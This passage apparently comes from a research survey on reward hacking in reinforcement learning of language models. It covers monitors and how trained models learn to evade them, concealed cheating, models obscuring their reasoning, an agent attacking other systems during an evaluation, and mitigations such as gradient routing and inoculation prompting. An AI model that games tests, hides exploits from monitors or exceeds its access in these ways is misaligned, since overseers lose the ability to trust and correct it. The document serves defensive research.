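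For example, take two monitors that each miss 10 percent of exploits. One misses them at random, so every version of the exploit has the same 10 percent chance of getting through and earns 0.8 on average. Rewriting the exploit therefore doesn't help. The other monitor always misses one version, which initially makes up a tenth of the exploits. That version earns 3.5 every time, while all the others earn 0.5. Training makes it more common until it has replaced the others, and the unchanged monitor then catches nothing.

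Ward and colleagues' arithmetic game, where penalising one exploit left another in 26 percent of rollouts, is an extreme case.

False alarms also do more harm when they follow a pattern. Random ones add noise that tends to average out over many rollouts, but a monitor that consistently flags a harmless feature of legitimate code teaches the model to avoid that feature. If most correct solutions have it, the model becomes worse at the task.

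Wong and colleagues found that models learned to evade realistic monitors. In the first three runs with the Qwen judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent. On the same rollouts, the accuracy of three other language models that had played no part in training fell by 30 to 34 percent. Different judges evidently share some blind spots, so a second judge offers less independent protection than one would expect from its accuracy on ordinary examples. The researchers caution that stronger judges or better-prompted ones might not share these blind spots.

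A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were almost equally accurate on stored answers, at 85 and 86 percent. But models trained with GLM as the monitor solved 19.4 percent of the test puzzles, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained with Qwen. Letting the monitor reason before it answered helped Qwen and made GLM worse.

Developers can also train a monitor against a model that learns to evade it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* first trains a "hacker" model to earn high reward without being detected, and keeps updating an "auditor" to recognise its latest exploits. The developers then freeze the auditor and, while training the real model, use it to estimate the probability that each answer is genuine. The training program scales down the reward when that probability is low.

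On coding tasks, this reduced the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gamed the tests from 56.9 to 18.4 percent, while its success on held-out tests rose from 37.1 to 38.4 percent. The model still gamed the tests nearly five times as often as before RL, when the rate was 3.8 percent. The defence also partly worked against types of exploit that the auditor had not trained on.

Wu and Tang tried a detector that needed no examples of coding exploits. They used 60 pairs of everyday sentences to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with taking illegitimate shortcuts, then scaled down the reward of rollouts that scored high on it. Cheating fell from 99.9 to 24.9 percent in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9 to 15.1 percent in Llama-3.2-3B. The description of the method seems incomplete, because the paper describes measuring this activity at the end of the prompt, where it would be identical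 for every rollout in a group.

### How strong the monitor's signal should be

A monitor has to affect the reward enough to make cheating unattractive, but if it dominates the reward, the model mainly learns to avoid being flagged. Wong and colleagues measured this balance by dividing the average size of the penalty by the average size of the other rewards during the first 20 steps, before cheating had spread. They then varied the size of the penalty, the threshold for flagging a rollout, and whether the penalty was fixed or grew with the monitor's score.

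Stronger signals reduced cheating, with a correlation of −0.65 between signal strength and the share of runs that failed. They also made probes less sensitive to exploits during training, though this correlation was weaker, at −0.24. The worst results came from a penalty that grew with the probe's score and could reach 6 points. In 40 percent of those runs, the model stopped solving puzzles and gave useless answers that the monitor did not flag. Almost every rollout lost some reward under this penalty, so being correct no longer made enough difference to the reward.

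Their design advice is more specific than simply choosing the most accurate monitor:

- Set the threshold low enough to catch most exploits, and accept more false alarms.
- Test whether the monitor's errors follow a pattern that a model could learn.
- Use a more capable judge when relying on a language model.
- Use screening with probes. It prevented the loss of sensitivity, although exploits that the probe already missed could still spread. Screening brought no benefit with judges.
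- Include easier tasks, so that honest work earns reward more often.

The researchers tried this advice in two other environments. In one, the model answered patients' medical questions. It earned a reward of 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient's own suggestion. An ordinary probe penalty did not reduce this sycophancy. The improved penalty lowered it by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole, but also reduced performance by 1.2 points. An improved judge lowered sycophancy by 23.2 points without reducing performance.

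Catching more exploits meant wrongly flagging many other answers. At the threshold used, the improved medical probe flagged 75 percent of the sycophantic answers in a test set, but also 48 percent of the others. Screening at that rate discards about half of the useful training data.

In the biography environment, where the model invents facts to seem detailed, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points and the improved probe by only 9. The probe had detected 68 percent of the hacks in stored examples but detected only about 30 percent of those that appeared as hacking spread. Models trained with the judge scored 0.32 for correctness, much better than the 0.11 of models trained without a monitor but below the 0.49 of models trained with the intended reward.

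The researchers chose these thresholds using examples from the two environments, so they already knew which behaviour they wanted to prevent. They say that building monitors that need less of this knowledge is an open problem. They also conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

### Does optimisation favour undetected violations?

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that the problem with monitors comes from RL's own incentives. Baum starts with an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more reward on average, optimisation can favour an agent that treats the rule as an obstacle to get around rather than as evidence of what the developers want.

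Baum makes a similar case about *motivated reasoning*, which works backwards from a desired conclusion to a justification for it. Training can favour such reasoning even when the reasoning itself is not graded. Further training may then make the agent better at escaping the monitor, and so less safe. Baum argues that improving the monitor helps but starts a contest that developers might not be able to risk losing even once.

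The argument depends first on there being a net gain in reward from breaking the rule. There was one with the ordinary probe in the table above but not with the 90-percent-accurate monitor, so developers have some control over this. Wu and Tang's experiments confirm that the balance of rewards matters. The more tightly they limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, the sooner their models returned to overwriting the tests.

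When inspectors miss some violations, economists' standard remedy is to punish the ones they catch more severely. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, point out that penalties for AI agents are not limited by ability to pay, because the developer writes the reward. In their model, rare audits with large penalties can deter every type of agent, as long as evidence survives attempts to conceal it and agents cannot learn in advance when an audit will happen. If agents can erase the evidence, developers have to make concealment harder or reduce the gain from violations, for example by giving agents credit for stopping.

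This remedy does not carry over directly to GRPO. Suppose eight of 16 rollouts cheat successfully, the other eight fail honestly, and an audit has a 1 percent chance of catching each exploit. With a penalty of 1,000, the average reward is −6.5 for cheating and 0.5 for honest failure. But in 92 percent of groups, the audit catches nothing and every exploit gets an advantage of +1. In most of the others, the audit catches one exploit, which gets an advantage of −3.87 however large the penalty, and the other rollouts get a small positive advantage. The average advantage of an exploit is about +0.9, so training strengthens cheating even though its average reward is much lower.

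*TAP* argues that, for rare violations in general, training on groups in which nothing goes wrong keeps reinforcing the risky behaviour. In its experiments, multiplying the penalties by 4 or 8 sometimes made violations rarer, but the agents did not check more carefully before acting. Not dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the size of the penalty, but could make updates very large and unstable.

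A penalty can also change what kind of cheating pays. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models a penalty that takes away the reward of detected cheating, much like the standard 3-point penalty. If v is the reward for cheating, d₀ the chance of detecting open cheating, d_K the chance of detecting concealed cheating, and c the cost of concealment, then concealed cheating pays better than open cheating when

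v × (d₀ − d_K) > c

With v = 3, d₀ = 0.9 and d_K = 0.3, concealment is worthwhile whenever it takes less than 1.8 in effort. The penalty can still eliminate cheating on tasks that the model can solve, if honest work takes little enough effort. The danger is greatest on unsolvable tasks, where honest work gets no reward. Removing the reward for cheating, for instance by closing the loophole, removes the incentive for both open and concealed cheating, which is a reason to keep repairing environments even when a monitor is in place.

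Incentives alone do not show that an agent will see rules as obstacles. An agent that follows a rule because it understands the purpose earns the same reward as one that follows it for fear of detection, if they behave alike. But the Hugging Face break-in offers some evidence of the attitude Baum describes. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed. According to Gans and Holden, they kept attacking other systems because they expected a check on how they had obtained the answers and wanted to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader did not check this. The break-in happened during an evaluation, so it does not show which part of training produced the behaviour.

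*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) provides more direct evidence of motivated reasoning. It trained models on tasks whose rewards conflicted with a written set of principles, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to rate how genuine their reasoning was. On every task, the models increasingly reasoned in ways that justified breaking the principles. GRPO can produce this even if no grader reads the reasoning, because it reinforces any bad argument that came before a successful exploit. However, these ratings depend on another language model's judgement, and the researchers warn that such justifications can mislead a monitor.

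Penalising the reasoning itself is not a reliable solution. OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker tried this in 2025, using a monitor that read the chain of thought. According to Wong and colleagues' summary of the result, such penalties can fail to suppress reward hacking and can lead models to obscure their reasoning. Later research found that monitors which see only the outputs may have the same effect. The models used in 2025 have since been replaced, but the result is still a reason for developers to keep the chain of thought out of the reward.

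Baum's claim that more training can reduce safety is best supported where a monitor's errors follow a pattern. A model can't learn to exploit random errors, and it may find less to exploit in an auditor that has trained against an adapting opponent. But one of Wong and colleagues' runs shows how the problem can develop unnoticed. Their probe had a low threshold and at first flagged about 60 percent of rollouts. The model never learned to cheat, so these flags were all false alarms, and they almost disappeared by the end of training. When the researchers tested the probe on exploits from other runs, it caught 48 percent of them, down from 89 percent. A developer watching only the training run would have seen no cheating and a monitor that seemed to be getting more accurate.

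## Limiting what the model's weights learn from an exploit

Lowering the reward when a monitor flags an exploit makes training favour exploits the monitor misses. Developers can instead leave the reward alone and control how a suspected exploit changes the model. The exploit then gets the same reward whether or not the monitor flags it, so the model gains nothing by hiding it or switching to another. For this to work, whatever the model learns from the exploit has to end up where developers can remove it before deployment.

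### How gradient routing works

The *gradient* is the set of small changes to a model's weights that would make rewarded text more likely. *Gradient routing* blocks part of the gradient depending on the training example, so that different examples change different weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique and tested it on small networks. In the RL test, a network learned to walk to two kinds of square on a tiny grid. With labels for only 1 percent of the data, the researchers could confine the two behaviours to different parts of the network and switch one off.

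In October 2026, Ward and colleagues adapted the idea to RL on language models. Their method, GRAFT, keeps the original model fixed and adds two small sets of trainable weights, or *adapters*. The *retain adapter* should learn the intended skills and the *forget adapter* should learn the exploits. In Qwen3-8B, the two together add about 0.7 percent to the model's size. Each training step has four parts:

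1. With both adapters switched on, the model writes rollouts in the environment that contains the loophole, and the grader scores them as usual.
2. A monitor flags the rollouts in which it detects an exploit.
3. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters. Flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. In a second environment without loopholes, the *anchor* environment, the model writes rollouts with only the retain adapter switched on. These update the retain adapter.

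After training, the developers delete the forget adapter and deploy what remains. In simplified form, the update rules are

change to retain adapter = g(unflagged) + g(anchor)

change to forget adapter = g(unflagged) + 2 × g(flagged)

where g is the ordinary GRPO gradient from those rollouts. The doubling compensates for the blocked half of the update. Without it, the model would learn flagged exploits more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would again be acting as a kind of penalty. The anchor rollouts are there because the deployed model will have only the retain adapter, and the rest of the training never runs the model in that form.

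GRAFT also changes how the program calculates advantages. It subtracts the mean reward of the group's unflagged rollouts from each reward, but still divides by the standard deviation of all the group's rewards. In the earlier group with one flagged exploit, one honest solution and fourteen failures, the exploit and the honest solution each get +2.82 and each failure gets −0.20. The fifteen unflagged advantages sum to zero. With the ordinary mean, they would sum to −2.65, so the negative advantages used to train the retain adapter would outweigh the positive ones.

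GRAFT gives the exploit as high an advantage as the honest solution, so it trains the model to cheat. Screening reinforces only the exploits that the monitor fails to detect.

### Results with Qwen3-8B

The main test used the arithmetic game from *Countdown-Code*, with a monitor that detected only one of the three ways to cheat. A penalty based on this monitor had led the model to switch to another exploit. The anchor environment consisted of medium and hard programming puzzles.

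During training with GRAFT, the model replaced the test with a trivial one in up to 38 percent of rollouts. Once Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, it cheated in only 1.6 percent, counting all types of exploit. That is below the 4.7 percent at which it had cheated before RL. On a version of the game without a loophole, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the model before RL. (Figures in the paper's appendix, 79.2 and 60.2 percent, imply a gain of 19 points.)

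Two control experiments help explain the result. When the researchers trained only in the anchor environment, the model did not learn to cheat but improved only slightly at the game. When they used both adapters but let every rollout update both, the model solved as many problems as with GRAFT but still cheated in about 22 percent of rollouts after they deleted one adapter. Deleting some of the new weights is therefore not enough, and training also has to use the monitor's flags to choose which weights each rollout updates.

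The forget adapter also learned to cheat in ways other than the flagged exploit. The researchers tested the model on programming puzzles whose prompts closely resembled those of the arithmetic game. With both adapters on, it cheated in 39.6 percent of answers, mostly by writing the expected outputs into its code, which is not possible in the arithmetic game. Without the forget adapter, the rate was 9.9 percent, compared with 11.5 percent before RL. A model trained with the penalty also carried its cheating over to the puzzles, at a rate of about 39 percent, and it had no adapter that the developers could delete.

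This transfer depended heavily on the prompt. In four of five variants that looked less like the training prompts, the complete model cheated at about the same rate as before RL. Deleting the forget adapter in those variants only lowered performance, by 3 to 7 points.

GRAFT's advantage also shrank when Ward and colleagues closed the loophole on half of the prompts and told the model it was closed. All the methods then performed about equally well on the game. Inoculation prompting (requesting or permitting the exploit during training) reduced cheating as much as GRAFT did.

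### Smaller and larger models

The same team tested GRAFT on SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model, in six toy environments. One was the question-answering task in which words such as "indeed" and "actually" earned extra reward. The model was too weak for a separate anchor environment to be useful, so the researchers used the same environment for the anchor rollouts and subtracted 2 points from flagged ones. This version combines routing and penalties, although the retain adapter was exposed to the penalty much less than an ordinary penalised model.

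Models trained with penalties or screening kept cheating, almost entirely in ways the monitor could not detect. Models trained with GRAFT cheated less than those trained with any other method and did better on the task than the original model, but often did worse on it than models trained with a penalty. The same pattern held when the monitor randomly missed half, three quarters or nine tenths of the exploits it could recognise.

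Without the anchor rollouts, task performance here fell to nearly zero in two of the toy environments and below the original model's in a third. In the arithmetic game, leaving them out made no significant difference.

In the largest experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B to imitate stronger models' recorded attempts at programming tasks, rather than using RL. Half of the attempts contained exploits, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of those. They then gave the trained model 99 new tasks and told it to get past the checks without doing the work. It cheated on none of them, compared with about 80 percent when the training did not use routing. The untrained model and a model trained only on honest attempts each cheated on roughly 30 percent.

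Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring such an instruction may be undesirable, since a user might have good reason to ask for weaknesses in a test. Without the instruction, the results were much less clear. With most methods, the model cheated on fewer than 5 percent of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run.

### Why undetected exploits did not spread

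Unflagged rollouts update the retain adapter even when they contain an exploit, so GRAFT could fail in the same way as screening. Ward and colleagues propose three reasons why it did not.

The first explanation is that the detected exploit crowds out the others by leaving less to gain from them. This fits the arithmetic game, but it cannot explain the 32-billion-parameter experiment, which had a fixed set of examples, or the toy environments in which the model kept sampling undetected exploits throughout training.

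An undetected exploit may also change the weights less if the forget adapter already makes it likely. Rewarding a token pushes up its score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the forget adapter has raised p from 1 to 90 percent, each occurrence pushes the score up about a tenth as much. But in RL, a more probable exploit also appears in more rollouts, which works against this effect.

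The remaining explanation is *absorption*. If the forget adapter already contains features useful for cheating, an update from an undetected exploit may strengthen those features and add little to the retain adapter. In an early demonstration, Cloud and colleagues confined a language model's learning about the word "California" to a single internal dimension. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension, although the researchers had not routed them there. The evidence for absorption in GRAFT is weak because exploratory measurements did not show updates separating clearly between the two adapters.

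All three explanations hold only if the monitor catches a good share of the exploits, or exploits similar to the ones it misses. In one toy environment, the model added three-digit numbers and earned extra reward for the same emphatic words. When the researchers swapped which exploits the monitor could see and which it could not, the GRAFT-trained model cheated in about 60 percent of cases. Before training, 14.7 percent of answers in this environment contained an exploit, and the swapped monitor could have seen only about a fifth of those.

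The crowding-out effect also conflicts with repairing environments, because it works only while the detected exploit keeps earning reward. If developers close that loophole halfway through a run, the undetected exploits become more valuable, and when the model succeeds with one without being flagged, that success updates the adapter the developers intend to keep.

GRAFT can also fail when the model cheats too much. In another toy environment, the model could copy out a list of numbers instead of sorting it. When the prompts didn't clearly show where copying would earn reward, the model copied everywhere and stopped sorting, so the retain adapter had no correct examples to learn from. A penalty did slightly better because it made sorting worthwhile on more of the prompts. Even in successful runs, some useful skill may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed.

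### Supplying the unwanted behaviour in advance

GRAFT's forget adapter learns to cheat during the run. Two related methods prepare a removable source of cheating before the run, to reduce the training pressure on the model's own weights to learn it.

In *preventative steering*, developers collect rollouts with and without exploits, calculate the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets, and add that difference to the model's activity throughout training. Adding the difference pushes the model towards cheating, and developers stop adding it when they deploy the model.

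In the arithmetic game, preventative steering reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer problems than with GRAFT. The tendency to cheat also carried over to other tasks. After Ward and colleagues removed the steering, the model cheated in about 43 percent of its answers on the programming puzzles that resembled the game, roughly four times the rate before RL.

The other method is to train a removable adapter on the unwanted behaviour, freeze it, and then train a second adapter on the real task with the first one attached. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared this with preventative steering in nine supervised fine-tuning experiments, where the unwanted traits included sycophancy and hate speech. The frozen adapters offered the best trade-offs on average, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much. Preventative steering worked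 well in two of the three experiments where a prompt could not reliably produce the unwanted trait, and the adapters worked well in all three.

Both methods need examples of the behaviour before training starts, so they are less useful against an exploit nobody has seen. GRAFT depends on a monitor that can detect at least some exploits, but its forget adapter can learn from any flagged exploits the model discovers. In the experiment with Qwen3-32B, it outperformed a frozen adapter trained on the same labelled exploits.

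### Discounting by an internal "shortcut" score

The shortcut detector from the previous section, published in April 2026, scales down the reward of rollouts that look suspicious. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, another version of their paper on the detector, also describe how cheating developed in their runs. They let two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, overwrite the function that tested their code. In all five runs of each model, cheating went through three phases:

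- For about ten steps, many rollouts replaced the tests, but the replacements contained real checks that the model's own code failed.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After that, they returned to replacing the tests, this time with print statements that checked nothing. This soon became the dominant behaviour.

Wu and Tang describe the first phase as failed hacking. It might also have been an honest misunderstanding, since a programmer who thought writing tests was part of the job would write real checks too. Either way, a developer who saw the replacements become rarer around step 15 would have been wrong to think the problem was going away. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never entered the third phase, but Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of them and still entered it.

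The detector's sentence pairs contrast gaming a measure with doing the work. In one pair, one sentence describes a worker who closes support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the other describes a worker who fixes the underlying problem. A rollout's score, s, is how far its internal activity lies along the resulting "shortcut" direction, and z is that score in standard deviations from the group's average.

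The score separated cheating from other rollouts almost perfectly, at 0.97 on the scale where 0.5 is chance. Directions for unrelated features such as formality scored between 0.51 and 0.57. The more successful of two ways to use the score is

new reward = reward × (1 − α × σ(z)) if z is above zero

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and α sets the strength. Rollouts with z at or below zero keep their reward. The program then calculates advantages from the new rewards, so despite its name, *Advantage Modification*, the method works like a penalty.

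Suppose half the rollouts in a group cheat successfully and those rollouts all have the same high score, so z is 1. With α = 1, an exploit's reward falls from 3.5 to 0.94, still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. With α = 2, it falls to −1.62. That may be why Phi-4-mini cheated in 84.0 percent of test answers at α = 1 but only 24.9 percent at α = 2. However, at α = 2, any honest, correct solution that scores even slightly above the group's average also loses its entire reward.

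With α = 2, the cheating rate also fell from 79.0 to 18.1 percent in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2 to 16.0 percent in Qwen3-8B. Phi-4-mini solved 12.0 percent of the test problems honestly, compared with 1.2 percent without a countermeasure and 15.2 percent after training without the loophole. A simpler alternative, which came fairly close, was a penalty based on the judgement of Claude Haiku 4.5, which was asked only the general question of whether a rollout exploited the evaluator. With this penalty, Phi-4-mini cheated in 31.6 percent of answers and solved 8.1 percent of the problems.

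The remaining cheating may partly result from comparing scores within a group. If every rollout in a group cheats, the ones that score below the average keep their full reward, so training favours cheating that looks less like a shortcut. The direction stayed almost unchanged during ordinary training with the loophole, but it might not remain a reliable sign of cheating in a longer run that rewards the model for scoring low on it.

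### Restricting updates to directions from clean training

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind *SimHack*) uses neither a monitor nor examples of exploits. It compares how a model's weights changed in a run with reward hacking and in a clean one. In the clean run, the main directions of change at steps 20 and 80 had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1. In the run with hacking, the similarity was about 0.2 lower on average, and below 0.1 in some layers.

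Their method, published in May 2026, therefore allows RL to change the weights only in directions that clean training has already used:

1. Train the model briefly on clean examples with supervised learning.
2. Split the resulting weight changes into separate directions, using singular value decomposition, and keep the K largest.
3. During RL, replace each gradient G with its projection onto those directions.

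The projection is

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

where the columns of U are the K trusted directions and Λ weights each one by its share of the clean change. For example, suppose clean training made 80 percent of its change along one direction and 20 percent along another. If an RL gradient has components of 1 and 1 along these and 5 along a third, untrusted direction, the projection turns them into 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

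The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. One baseline was *gradient regularisation*, which steers training towards regions where small weight changes make little difference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that learned reward models are more accurate in such regions, and reports that gradient regularisation worked better than a KL penalty. The table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole, at its peak and after one and two passes through the training data.

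| Method | Peak | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

These results may make the method's effect look more lasting than it is. With 5 or 10 directions, the model avoided the exploit only until about step 200. Judging by the batch sizes in the paper, two passes take about 190 steps, so the table stops just before that point. With a single direction, hacking did not become dominant within 400 steps, but such a tight restriction also limits how much the model can learn.

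The method also assumes that the clean examples cover everything the model will need to do later. A new skill may require weight changes that the warm-up never made, and the projection would remove those along with the exploits. It would not remove an exploit that changes the weights in the same directions as legitimate work. Deng, Huang and colleagues describe their study as preliminary.

### Optimising a prompt that people can edit

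Developers can also keep the learning out of the weights altogether. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used GEPA, a program that improves a model's system prompt without changing the model's weights. One language model, the executor, attempts ten tasks. A second, the optimiser, reads the attempts and their rewards and rewrites the executor's prompt. If the new prompt earns more reward on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool of candidates for further rewriting.

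The November 2026 paper tested this with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the executor in three environments with flawed rewards:

- In a multiple-choice quiz, half of the questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and following the hint earned the reward.
- In conversations about delusional ideas, the reward favoured agreement if the user seemed to trust AI uncritically.
- In a word puzzle, the model had to criticise its own answer. The grader read the criticism, so leaving it out could raise the score.

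The resulting prompts often stated the exploit plainly. One included an instruction to look for validation code in the question and choose the answer the code named, even if it was wrong. Another sorted users into believers and sceptics, with separate instructions for each. Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete only the instructions that described the exploit. This reduced cheating and raised the true reward in all three environments. In the word puzzle, cheating fell from 47.0 to 24.7 percent and the true reward rose from 0.39 to 0.49.

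Those figures are for an editing model that was told which exploit to remove. When it received only a general definition of exploiting the scoring, it did about as well in the first two environments, but in the word puzzle cheating fell only to 43.4 percent. It did not identify an instruction to leave out criticism as an exploit, because it had no information that users had asked for criticism. A person who knew the task would probably have identified it as one.

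Some edited prompts also still encouraged cheating through their framing, even with the obvious instructions deleted. For instance, describing the executor as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script was enough to make it copy the script's answer more often.

A prompt is still much easier to inspect than a model trained with RL. When the researchers had asked the optimiser to look for exploits, a language model judge found the exploit described in 93 percent of the prompts that caused frequent cheating in the word puzzle. Without that request, the judge found it in 32 percent, based on a single run. It found the exploit in 1 percent of the chains of thought of RL-trained models. Chain-of-thought monitoring is at a disadvantage here because these exploits need no reasoning, and the researchers do not expect prompts to have the same advantage for complex exploits.

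The method is also relatively efficient, since RL needed about 20 to 160 times as many attempts by the executor. But a single prompt can hold only a limited amount of information, and in two of the three environments no prompt earned as much reward as RL. The method may therefore be more useful for finding loopholes before RL begins. Developers could run GEPA in a new environment, read the prompts it produces and repair the flaws they describe.

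### What each method needs beforehand

| Method | Monitor or examples of exploits | Clean data or environment | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | A monitor that catches some of the exploits | An anchor environment, which may be essential | Little |
| Preventative steering | Rollouts with and without exploits | None | Little |
| Shortcut score | Pairs of sentences about gaming a measure | None | Reading internal activity for every rollout |
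| Projection | None | Clean examples for the warm-up | A short extra training run and a projection at every update |
| Prompt optimisation | None to find exploits, but an editor who can recognise them | None | Far fewer attempts than RL, plus a strong model as optimiser |

The projection and prompt optimisation require the least knowledge to use against an exploit that nobody has anticipated. However, the projection has been tested only once, on a small scale, and prompt optimisation loses some of what a model can learn through RL. Gradient routing has the strongest results on models trained with RL, but the researchers used monitors with simple blind spots and have not yet tried it with a language model as the monitor.

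### Searching while training continues

A model trained with GRAFT cheats openly until the developers delete the forget adapter. This is harmless in an arithmetic game, but an agent with software tools can do damage during training. In the OpenAI run described earlier, agents searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools while they were still learning. Deleting the adapter afterwards would not undo what such an agent had done, so developers would still need to isolate the training environment.

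The deployed model may also keep part of the habit of looking for exploits. In Ward and colleagues' arithmetic game, the model could see the test in its prompt, so it did not have to search for a loophole. In a larger environment, it might search for one, find nothing, and then solve the task honestly. A monitor that flags only completed exploits would not flag that rollout, so training on the search would update both adapters, including the one the developers keep.

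Developers could set the monitor to flag the search for exploits itself, but honest programmers also list files and read tests. With each false alarm, only the forget adapter would learn from the flagged part of an honest solution, and the model would lose that learning when the developers deleted the adapter.

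## Changing what the training prompt says about exploits

Developers can also change what a model learns from an exploit by rewording the training prompt. This requires no monitor and leaves the reward unchanged.

### Forbidding, ignoring or permitting an exploit

Suppose three developers train the same model on the coding puzzles whose tests it can overwrite. The first developer's prompt forbids cheating, the second's doesn't mention it, and the third's explains that the model may define run_tests() itself. In each case, one rollout in a group of 16 passes by overwriting the tests and the other 15 fail, so the rollout with the exploit gets an advantage of 3.87.

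The three updates are equally strong, but each one makes the exploit more likely in response to a different prompt.

| Training prompt | What the rewarded rollout did | What the model may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids the exploit | Disobeyed an instruction | Ignore instructions when that earns more |
| Doesn't mention it | Did something nobody asked for | Cheat on tasks like this one |
| Permits or requests it | Did what the prompt allowed | Cheat when told to |

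If a model already follows instructions, learning to cheat on request barely changes it. It is more worrying if the model learns to cheat when the prompt prohibits it, because it might also start to ignore instructions that have nothing to do with coding.

A prohibition can still help if it makes the exploit rare enough that it never turns up in training. *Countdown-Code* tested two prohibitions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the arithmetic game, after preliminary training that included a few cheating examples. Both held cheating below 20 percent and suppressed it faster than penalties did. But with the milder wording, the model solved only about 40 percent of the problems honestly. With the stricter wording, which warned that any trick would invalidate the solution, honest solving fell to zero, so at least 80 percent of rollouts must have failed the test. With penalties instead, honest solving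 kept improving.

Other prohibitions failed to stop the exploit. Golechha and colleagues trained models with prompts that asked them not to cheat, but the models learned to cheat anyway. In the Anthropic experiment that this work tried to reproduce, a similar instruction delayed the cheating, but the model ended up more misaligned once it had learned to cheat. A prohibition added only after training may also come too late. When Zhao and colleagues waited until test time to tell a model not to hack, it still cheated in 53.6 percent of its answers.

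### How inoculation prompting works

*Inoculation prompting* means requesting or permitting an unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and removing that text at deployment. Two teams introduced it in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, described the following procedure for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers:

1. Write several instructions that ask for the unwanted behaviour, such as code that passes only the visible test.
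2. Try each instruction on the untrained model and choose one that reliably produces the behaviour.
3. Add the instruction to every training prompt, without changing the example answers.
4. Train the model as usual.
5. Remove the instruction at deployment. Developers can also replace it with the opposite request, such as asking for a general solution.

In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B on programming problems in which every example answer only returned the value that would pass the visible test. Without inoculation, the model learned to do the same. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than the original model, even though all its training examples were cheats. The researchers think it still learned code syntax and how to follow instructions from those examples.

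The method is sensitive to wording. In an experiment on sycophancy, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. The trial in step 2 helps in choosing an instruction, because instructions that produced more of the behaviour before training generally gave better protection. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the original Qwen model cheat, but some still worked.

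Wichers and colleagues list further limits. Developers have to know in advance which behaviour they want to prevent. Longer training sometimes weakened the protection, and some inoculated models became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

### Exploits can remain when other misconduct does not

Inoculation prompting can affect how often the model cheats during training, how often it cheats after developers remove the inoculation text, and whether it learns other kinds of misconduct. When training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations, the result is called *emergent misalignment*.

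In *Inoculation Prompting*, the other team, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on several datasets, including one of insecure code and one of reward hacks. Adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment, but when tested without it, the models still wrote insecure code or hacked, depending on the dataset. Tan and colleagues suggest that this happened because their prompt described general malice rather than the specific behaviour.

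Misconduct that disappears in standard tests may also return under other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment with the same inoculation prompt, and the resulting GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. Tan and colleagues had already found that telling an inoculated model that it wrote insecure code could bring back broader misconduct, even though that text had not appeared in training and did not ask for misconduct.

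### Why asking for a behaviour can prevent learning it

Both teams give much the same explanation. If the prompt already makes the model produce the behaviour, the training examples are less surprising, so the model has less to learn from them. Gradient routing may benefit from the same effect once its forget adapter has made an exploit likely.

Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by teaching a model invented associations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write in capitals when its name in the system prompt was Alice and in Spanish when its name was Bob. Inoculation prompts that relied on these associations worked after this training but not before, so a prompt works only if it evokes the behaviour in the particular model being inoculated.

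A rival explanation is that the model ties whatever it learns to the wording of the training prompt, so any change to the prompt at deployment weakens the behaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites evidence that this explains part of the effect. It cannot explain the whole effect, because instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse in experiments by Wichers and colleagues.

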